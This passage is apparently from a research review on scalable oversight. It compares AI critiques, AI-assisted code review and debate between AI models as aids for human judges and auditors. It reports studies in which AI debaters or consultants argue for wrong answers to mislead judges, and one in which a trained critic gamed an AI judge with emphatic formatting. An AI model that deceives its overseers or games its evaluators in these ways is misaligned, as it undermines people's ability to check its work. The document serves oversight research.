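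To compare human critiques with CriticGPT's, the researchers asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code. They took about 50 minutes per example and could run the code. Some started from a blank form and others from a form already filled with CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who had written them.

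Reviewers alone found the fewest serious problems but also invented the fewest. CriticGPT alone found many more and invented more. Reviewers using CriticGPT found about as many as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, though still more than unaided reviewers. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering out false alarms.

For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred critiques that people wrote with CriticGPT's help to those written without it 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes this as people with CriticGPT "outperform[ing] those without help 60% of the time". The figure measures how often raters preferred one critique to the other, not how many more bugs reviewers caught or how often they made the right decision. CriticGPT alone did slightly better on the same measure, at 62.8%.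 OpenAI also acknowledges that trainers sometimes made mistakes after reading about bugs that CriticGPT had invented.

All the code in these comparisons contained a known bug, so they can't measure how often a critique would lead someone to reject sound code. A smaller experiment in the appendix to McAleese and colleagues' paper comes closer to an auditor's decision. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one working and one faulty, with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the working one and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices.

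The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak for the solutions it reviewed. They sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions good enough to make the choice difficult, but they produced only one critique per solution, using an early version of the critic. A stronger critic might have helped, but the benefit disappeared in the experiment that measured whether people reached the right verdict.

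The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. This result is weaker than it looks, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate, unselected sample. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the critic's skill at choosing which answers to recheck, which would be useful to an auditor even if the text of the critiques were not.

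### Judging critiques instead of answers

If it is easier to check an answer than to produce one, it may be easier still to check a critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 graduates with multiple-choice exam questions. Some answered a question from scratch. Others answered after reading two people's answers and reasoning, or after reading those plus two critiques of them.

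When people wrote all the text, accuracy rose at every level. In school mathematics, it was 66% when participants worked from scratch, 83% after they read two answers, and 91% after they also read critiques. The researchers added critiques of the critiques on two of the five tasks, and accuracy rose again, to 94% in mathematics.

However, each added level also pools more people's work, so the researchers compared each level with a majority vote among people at lower levels, using the same total effort. People who read critiques beat the best such vote by 4 points in mathematics, but by at most 1.6 points, about one question in 64, on the other four tasks. Judging a critique may be easier than judging an answer, but much of the apparent gain comes from having more people work on each question.

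The second experiment more closely resembles an auditor reading a transcript. The same people answered harder questions, and a small and a large version of the AI model Qwen2.5 wrote the answers and critiques.

| What people read | Maths, small model | Maths, large model | English, small model | English, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Two AI answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
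| Answers and critiques | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Answers, critiques and critiques of critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from reading the two AI answers. Critiques then raised accuracy in three of the four settings, by 2 to 8 points. Adding critiques of those critiques lowered it in three of the four. Each setting had 64 questions, so these later changes amount to one to five questions and could easily be due to chance. These results give little reason to expect that a third layer of argument will help an auditor.

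In three of the four settings, people who read the critiques were 5 to 9 points more accurate than the critiques themselves, so they were not just copying. But the researchers had removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. Auditors will face questions that the model always gets wrong, and the experiment can't show whether critiques would help with those. In a separate test without people, Wen and colleagues gave AI critics two wrong answers to the same question. One critic reached the right answer in 13.6% of cases and the other in 1.1%.

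### Reviewers follow the critic's list

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience, to review short programs. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 programs, ranging from poor documentation to logic errors. As in an ordinary code review, they didn't tell the developers how many issues there were. Developers reviewed a program alone, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that was presented as automatic but listed every planted issue. The researchers analysed 72 reviews.

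Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues whether they worked alone or started from ChatGPT's review. Those who started from the review reported more issues in total (an average of 11.8, compared with 7.7), but the extra ones were mostly minor. The study is too small to rule out that ChatGPT's review halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue.

ChatGPT's reviews changed where people looked. The reviews included an average of 42% of the planted issues, and developers who received them found few of the rest. Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments. They commented on 371 different lines of code with ChatGPT's help and 484 when working alone, so reviewers with ChatGPT's help were checking more of the same places.

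Developers given the complete list usually reported every planted issue. A good enough critic can therefore greatly increase the share of errors found, if reviewers accept its comments. Even these developers saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code. They were also no more confident, which suggests that their confidence was a poor measure of how much the critic had helped.

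*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports a small survey in which experienced developers criticised some AI comments as irrelevant or completely incorrect. The model was prompted to list only things to improve, which encourages complaints even about good code.

OpenAI has used an automatic reviewer on all its own code changes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but it is not an error detection rate. Some programmers may have changed correct code to satisfy the reviewer, and the figure leaves out bugs the reviewer missed.

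The most recent evidence from human reviewers comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI for examining the papers' code, which one said human reviewers would not do. One reported that checking the code confirmed an AI reviewer's claim of data leakage, in which information from the test data contaminates an analysis. Another said a criticism seemed correct but couldn't be certain without reading all the code. A third used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to check a criticism. Specific objections can lead experts to problems they would have missed, but these comments also show that experts sometimes accept an objection after a partial check or use another AI to check it.

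### The cost of false alarms

A critic can find more errors simply by complaining more. McAleese and colleagues built a way to adjust this. Their program searched through 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score:

score = estimated quality + *λ* × number of passages criticised.

Raising *λ* produces longer critiques that catch more real bugs and contain more invented ones. The researchers did not know which setting would help reviewers most. The designers of OpenAI's later code reviewer chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of showing a comment as

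P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 AI reports, 20 of which are seriously wrong. Working alone, the reviewer rejects 8 of the wrong reports and 4 of the 80 sound ones. A critic then objects to 16 of the wrong reports and 24 of the sound ones. The reviewer checks all 40 objections, upholds 14 of the 16 against wrong reports and 10 of the 24 against sound ones, and accepts every report the critic did not object to.

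| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports rejected (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Sound reports rejected (of 80) | 4 | 10 |
| Error detection rate | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |

The critic helps the reviewer catch six more errors but also leads to six more needless rejections. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the reviewer is no better off and has spent ten hours on 40 objections, at 15 minutes each. If accepting a wrong report is five times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the critic prevents net harm equal to 24 needless rejections, which may well justify the time.

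This trade-off gets worse as the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose only 5 of the 100 reports are wrong and all the rates stay the same. The critic now objects to 4 wrong reports and about 28 sound ones. Compared with working alone, the reviewer catches 1.5 more errors on average but rejects about 7 more sound reports. Even if checking took no time or effort, accepting a wrong report would have to be nearly five times as harmful as rejecting a sound one for the critic to be worth using.

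How the critic presents its objections also matters, because the reviewer in this example upheld 10 false ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that a critic Google DeepMind trained against an AI judge used bold type and capital letters to insist that flaws were catastrophic. Because the judge was an AI, this finding is not direct evidence about human readers.

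### When the critic finds nothing

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee of safety, but they did not measure how often this happens. They do report fewer cases in which approved code later needed a bug fix, which is encouraging, though other changes at the company could also explain the drop. The experiment with summaries can't show whether people trust clean reviews too much, because Saunders and colleagues made their critic produce objections even to perfect answers, so no labeller saw a clean review.

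A critic's lack of objections can be evidence that a report is correct. In the example with 20 wrong reports, the critic raised no objection to 60 reports, and 4 of those were wrong, so a clean review lowers the chance of an error from 20% to about 7%. But in the code-review experiment, ChatGPT found only 42% of the planted issues. If the critic had objected to the same share of the wrong reports, about 17% of the reports it cleared would be wrong. An auditor who doesn't know the critic's detection rate can't tell whether the chance of an error after a clean review is closer to 7% or 17%.

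Developers given ChatGPT's review in that experiment behaved somewhat as if it had cleared the code it did not mention. They found 50% of the planted issues, about the same as developers working alone. If they had kept the 42% that ChatGPT found and caught half of the rest themselves, they would have reached about 71%. This estimate is rough because the issues ChatGPT missed may have been harder than average. But Tufano and colleagues also conclude that the supplied reviews biased where developers looked, and the explanation is plausible because people often trust automated systems too much.

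A critic can also raise a false alarm and miss the real error in the same review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which tested only AI reviewers, included a function that used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. All five AI reviews objected to an assumption about how the data was sorted, missed the error in the method and declared the code correct. A reader who investigated the sorting issue and found it harmless could easily think they had checked the function properly.

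## Do debates help judges who cannot see the evidence?

When a critic raises a false alarm, the reviewer has to work out alone whether the objection is sound. In a debate, an opponent has both the chance and a reason to rebut it. Several research groups have tested debate with human judges, who usually could not see the text that would settle the question. The judges below are human unless identified as AI.

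These experiments are more like auditing a deliberation transcript than most experiments on single explanations or critiques are, because the judge reads an exchange between two speakers and must decide which answer to believe. But unlike these judges, an auditor can often consult the evidence and usually knows which answer the AI recommends.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose answers people cannot check directly. A human judge decides which debater said the most true and useful things, and that debater wins. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

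Their example is choosing a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. After each statement, the judge may feel sure and be wrong, because they haven't thought of the next point. The debate ends when neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge has heard only one line of argument out of many, but if both debaters are skilled, it contains the points hardest to answer.

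Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. Suppose a judge *H* can make only quick checks. If an AI offers a solution *x* to a question *q*, the judge can handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Now let an opponent offer any reply *y*. The first AI can be sure of winning only if

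there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where 1 means that the judge accepts the first AI's case. In other words, its opening statement has to survive every possible reply. Each further turn adds another layer. With enough turns and perfect play, debate can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE.

Counting the prime numbers below a million shows how this works. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 splits, only one number remains. The judge can then catch a false total by checking whether that number is prime, even if they could never count all the primes.

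The argument assumes that the judge can settle the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues admit that people may believe whatever they want to hear, or lose track of a long debate even if they understand each step. They also assume that the debaters are about equally strong and reveal only genuine evidence. Two AIs can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody can show the judge the coin.

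In the original proposal, both AIs may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The debates serve mainly to train the AI, which could then answer questions without debating. Most later experiments assign one side the wrong answer, and those with human judges have used human debaters or AI models not trained through debate. These experiments therefore test whether reading a debate helps a judge, which is closer to an auditor's concern, but they don't test the full proposal.

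Irving and colleagues also ran a small test with an AI judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, could see the whole image. When they took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance. The debaters' extra information represented greater intelligence, and later researchers used the same substitution with human judges.

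### Short arguments and a quick look at the story

The main experiments use QuALITY, a collection of hard reading questions, many about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. The judge chooses between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. In what became the standard design, the debaters read the story, while the judge sees only the question, the two answers, the debaters' arguments and the passages they quote. Because the story is fiction, judges can rarely rely on what they already know.

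The first two studies let judges look at the story briefly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. Then 194 crowd workers judged the answers, with 90 seconds to consult the story. Seeing the quotations raised their accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. Accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer, 72% to 74% with the story and quotations, and 68% to 72% with the story, quotations and arguments.

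Because the writers worked separately, nobody had refuted the false arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a counter-argument to each side. The researchers kept the 16 best judges from a pool of 32 and gave them five minutes per judgment. With only the story and quotations, judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and the error rates were almost equal when judges had a stronger reason to abstain.

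In a sample that the researchers graded, the writers' arguments for the right answer scored higher on average than those for the wrong one, yet judges who read the arguments did no better. Distrust may be part of the reason. In a survey after the first study, 21 of 91 workers said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

### When the judge cannot see the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the entire story from the judge. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debating team and six of the researchers. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancies, which had only one speaker.

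With human speakers, judges were 84% accurate after debates and 74% accurate after consultancies (*p* = 0.04). With GPT-4 as the speaker, their accuracy did not differ measurably (78% after debates and 80% after consultancies).

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal the key evidence. Readers of single explanations also tend to miss omissions. Debate has an advantage here because the opponent can quote the missing passage. GPT-4 was much worse at misleading people. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough for judges to notice.

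The result with human speakers is encouraging but not very firm. The team began collecting debates in February 2023, then added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, and the participants changed over that time. The statistical test also treated the debates as independent, although several shared a story or a question.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then found a clear benefit with AI debaters. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words for the whole transcript. Each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive. The researchers chose 21 judges from 30 recruits, based on their agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations, and collected 953 judgments from them on 47 questions.

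Judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% with consultancy. On a separate batch of questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were 60% accurate. Judges who read a finished transcript were as accurate as those who could question the debaters. Reading a finished transcript most closely resembles auditing in this group of experiments, since a person read a fixed record of an exchange between AIs and decided what to believe.

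Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. On finished debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those were right. An organisation could use a confidence threshold to decide which conclusions need a second auditor, but the right threshold may vary. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident after a human debate were right only 88% of the time.

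### What changed between the failures and the successes

| Study | Speakers | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Writers | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% (quotations) |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Writers | 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% (quotations) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | None | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
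| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | None | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | None | 88% | 78% (consultancy) |

Judges depended on the debaters because they could not see the story. People who could only guess were right 60% of the time, so a transcript could have improved accuracy considerably. Judges with a few minutes and some well-chosen quotations could often find the answer themselves.

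The two later studies also used a different comparison. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has the relevant quotations, and found that they don't. The later studies compared debate with a consultant who could leave out unfavorable quotations. Neither showed human judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, so some of the benefit of debate may come simply from seeing evidence for both answers.

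Other findings by Khan and colleagues support this explanation. In a survey, 81% of their human judges said they relied mostly on quotations. AI judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotations, less accurate when they saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the arguments. The debater defending the wrong answer could apparently mislead judges more with its own arguments than with quotations from the story.

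Those quotations were reliable because a program compared each one with the story, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and marked it as verified or unverified. Judges knew to trust only the verified ones. The program could confirm that a quotation appeared in the story, but not that the debater had used it fairly. It was up to the opponent to challenge unfair use. Ordinary transcripts may have no such check. In the log of the ventilator debate, for example, two inaccurate citations were unmarked. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

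The number of turns probably matters less. Debate still did not help judges in the second study by Parrish and colleagues, which used two turns, and the AI judges used by Khan and colleagues did best after one or two rounds. However, Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. They don't report how often judges stopped that early and were right, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether stopping early caused the mistakes.

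Debater skill seems to matter more, especially skill in finding the right passage. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and it often repeated itself. Even with GPT-4 Turbo, the side with the right answer used evidence poorly in 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly. When Khan and colleagues replaced it with two less persuasive models, human judges were less accurate, although they judged a different set of questions.

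With AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasiveness raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that AI judges became more accurate when debaters had trained to win, but found no such improvement when consultants had trained to persuade. If this holds for human readers, better models will make debate transcripts more useful but won't make one-sided explanations safer. Differences in persuasive skill can't fully explain the earlier failures, since Parrish and colleagues also used capable writers.

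### Consultants who are usually right

Debate's lead over consultancy is weak evidence about an AI that is usually right, because researchers make the consultant wrong half the time. Few people would keep using an assistant with that error rate. The researchers had good reasons for choosing it, though. Michael and colleagues wanted a worst case, in which an AI has learned to sound truthful without being truthful, and the even split stops judges from scoring well by always agreeing with the consultant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) similarly treats consultancy as a baseline that may lead judges to trust an AI too much.

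The figures from Michael and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what happens with a better AI. Judges rejected 60% of the wrong answers that human consultants defended. If consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% means they accepted about 88% of the right ones. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, judges accept and reject a consultant's answers at these same rates, and debate leads them to the right answer 84% of the time whichever answer the AI prefers.

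| Estimates for an AI that is right 90% of the time | Accuracy | Error detection rate | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 84% | 2% |
| Consultancy | 85% | 60% | 5% |
| Accepting everything | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Debate no longer has its ten-point lead in accuracy over consultancy, which catches up once the AI is right about 86% of the time. Accepting every answer is more accurate than either format. Debate still catches the most errors, so it would be the least harmful of the three options if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 1.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, a condition that a safety review would easily meet.

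These estimates probably overstate how much debate helps. When an AI gets a question wrong, the copy assigned to defend the right answer may not understand why that answer is right and may defend it badly. By contrast, the human debaters in the experiment had read the story, and careful readers had answered the questions correctly.

It is fairer to compare debate with open consultancy, in which the AI picks its own side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using only AI judges. Their consultant chose the right answer on 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

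The AI judges found the open consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the same AI had to defend its chosen answer against an opponent in a debate, the judges rejected many more of its wrong answers but also some more of its right ones. Even so, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy on the hidden-article questions. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both formats, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy. For this test, Kenton and colleagues reused existing consultancies and debates in which the assigned answer happened to be the one the AI would have chosen.

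An auditor could therefore become less accurate with a debate transcript and still have good reason to want one. In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story, so adopting its answers would probably have been more accurate than having people judge its debates, which they did with 88% accuracy. But adopting the AI's answers would be a poor policy if it had a reason to mislead, or if a few wrong answers could do serious damage.

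In the experiments, one of the two answers is always right, and someone always defends it. A real panel may offer several wrong answers, or agree on a wrong one. The judges also started with almost no opinion. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* address the different problem of judges who already hold a view.

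### Judges who have the same evidence

Some auditors are in nearly the same position as the judges in these experiments. A lawyer with 10,000 pages of documents and one afternoon can't read everything, and could benefit from two AIs that each look for the passages the other left out. Unlike the judges, the lawyer can open the file and read the text around a quotation. But many auditors are checking a short report, a calculation or a page of code, and can examine all of it.

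Much of debate's benefit disappears when AI judges can see the evidence themselves. Kenton and colleagues found that, on questions about an article, every AI judge did best by reading the article without any debate. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate still beat a consultant who was wrong half the time, but gave little or no advantage over answering directly. GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debates between copies of the stronger Gemini Pro 1.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain, and the weakest judge did worse with debate. These models may be bad at judging debates, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for people.

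Debate can still help an AI judge that sees everything, under some conditions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked weak AI judges to mark stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. The critic in each debate could agree or disagree with the solution, so it didn't have to defend a falsehood. Compared with open consultancy, debate helped in three of five model pairings, reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in rejections of correct solutions.

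In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did less of their own checking once they had a critic's opinion. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and human auditors may behave differently. But if a second opinion replaces an auditor's own checking, that loss could easily cancel out the benefit.

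Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's first response. In the three pairings where debate helped, 94% to 99% of the AI judges' verdicts stayed the same and accuracy did not measurably change, so almost all the information useful to these judges was in the critic's first response.

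## Can a debate correct a judge who starts with a false belief?

In the hidden-text experiments, most judges had no opinion about the answer before the debate began, but auditors often have one, from their training or something they once read, and it may be wrong. Two studies asked human judges what they believed before and after a debate between AIs.

### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

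The judges then assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They first answered true or false and rated their confidence. They then spent about 11 minutes questioning either two copies of GPT-4o that defended opposite answers, or a single GPT-4o consultant that was wrong about half the time. The AIs could cite web pages, including misinformation the researchers had collected so that the false side would have sources. The judges could read only the arguments and couldn't see the sources.

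| | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The improvements from debate reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics was not statistically significant.

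The sceptics' first answers were almost as accurate as everyone else's, so a sceptical outlook was a poor predictor of who was wrong about a particular claim. The study is therefore better evidence about judges with different outlooks than about judges with false beliefs.

Rahman and colleagues also did not assign judges to the two formats at random. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges had more practice and were probably more careful readers, which could explain some of debate's advantage.

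### Little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) tested this more directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited people online for five experiments and kept 507 responses. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, including exascale computers, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used these answers to form two groups of roughly equal size, one with a true general belief and one with a false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research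 and then decided such flights were not viable. The false specific statement always fitted the false general belief, so people with that belief were likely to choose it.

Next, participants read a finished debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. Participants then answered the specific question again.

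This resembles an auditor's task in form, because participants read a short, fixed record of two AIs disagreeing. But the AIs came from one model and were assigned their sides, and the participants had no AI recommendation to accept or reject. The researchers also told participants not to look anything up, whereas an auditor could confirm in seconds that Concorde flew.

Among the 92 people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). It rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with a false general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a true one. Another 80 people questioned a single Claude consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than after debate.

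The judges' accuracy started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the false statements were written to appeal to people with a false general belief. If the debate had only confused every judge into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. After the judges read the debate, accuracy was 57.6%, with 39 of the 92 judges wrong. A result at least that good would not be very unlikely if they had all guessed.

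In two further experiments, participants also read a debate and answered again before doing anything else. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points among 127 people in one and by 3.8 points among 105 in the other. Across all three experiments, the 324 readers' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly better than guessing. The combined gain is about 10 points, compared with 16 in the first experiment alone.

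Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. But they compare each format only with its own starting point, and report no direct test between the two for human judges. A rough calculation from their figures puts debate's gain 19 points above consultancy's for people judging alone (95% confidence interval about 2 to 36), and 13 points above it for all 324 readers (about −3 to 28). Debate probably did better, but the evidence for this is weaker than the two separate results suggest. Average pay also differed, at £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate.

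In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. If the debate about the flight ban had convinced them that supersonic aircraft existed, they should also have done better on a question about a Concorde crash. Their accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than chance. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related claims because this figure is close to the 57.6% for claims that people had read about. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to 13 points, so the benefit for related claims might be much smaller.

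The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. They count it as true that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which is disputable, depending on what counts as an organ. Debaters also had to argue consistently from the general belief behind their side, so the AI defending the false statement about the flight ban had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. That claim is easier to refute than most mistakes an auditor will meet.

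### Protecting right answers more than correcting wrong ones

Overall accuracy combines people who moved from a wrong answer to a right one with people who moved the other way. Both studies published percentages that can be used to separate these two groups. The technology figures for debate cover all 324 readers.

| | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
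| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Technologies, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Technologies, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, debate corrected no more wrong first answers than consultancy did. Debate had an advantage because judges who started with the right answer were much less likely to change their minds after a debate than after a consultancy. When a consultant argued against a judge's right answer about COVID-19, the judge gave it up in 71 of 140 sessions. In a debate, the second AI would have defended that answer.

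Debate can correct a false belief, but more than half of the people who started with a wrong answer kept it. Confident people were the least likely to change their answers. After a COVID-19 debate, judges changed 61.5% of the wrong answers they had first held with low confidence (up to 40%), compared with 33.3% of those they had held with at least 70% confidence. Carro and colleagues also found somewhat larger gains among people who were less confident at first, but the difference was not statistically significant. A transcript is therefore least likely to help an auditor who is confident in a mistaken view.

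A consultant that is usually right would correct more false beliefs than a debate. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started out wrong and heard a consultant argue for the right answer changed their minds 75% of the time. Across all judges, including those who started out right, 84% of sessions with a right consultant ended in a correct judgment, compared with 37% with a wrong one. If those rates held for a more accurate AI, consultancy would give higher overall accuracy than debate once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time after consultancy and 70% after debate. But they would catch only 37% of the AI's errors after consultancy, compared with about 70% after debate, assuming debate worked equally well whichever answer the AI preferred.

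### Confidence after a debate

Judges' confidence was more informative after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Only the score after debate was better than 0.25, and only slightly. Even then, people who were more than 80% confident were right less often than they thought.

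In the technology study, the researchers examined what would happen if an organisation relied only on confident judgments. Accuracy was 61.3% across all pooled judgments, 74.0% for those with at least 75% confidence, and 75.0% for those with at least 85%, which made up 27.6% of the total. Confident judgments were more accurate, but one in four of the most confident was still wrong. In Khan and colleagues' debates, which had verified quotations, judges with similar confidence were right far more often, so a confidence threshold that works for one kind of transcript could be badly misleading for another.

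### Adding more judges

An organisation might ask several people to judge a debate if one reader is often wrong. Carro and colleagues tested this after their experiments by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. A simple majority vote was right for 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident members' votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% before and 65.3% after, the highest accuracy for human judges in the study. After the debate, weighted voting was right for only 2 more groups than simple voting, a difference that could easily be luck.

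Probability theory explains why voting should help a little. If three people are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the chance that a majority is right is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

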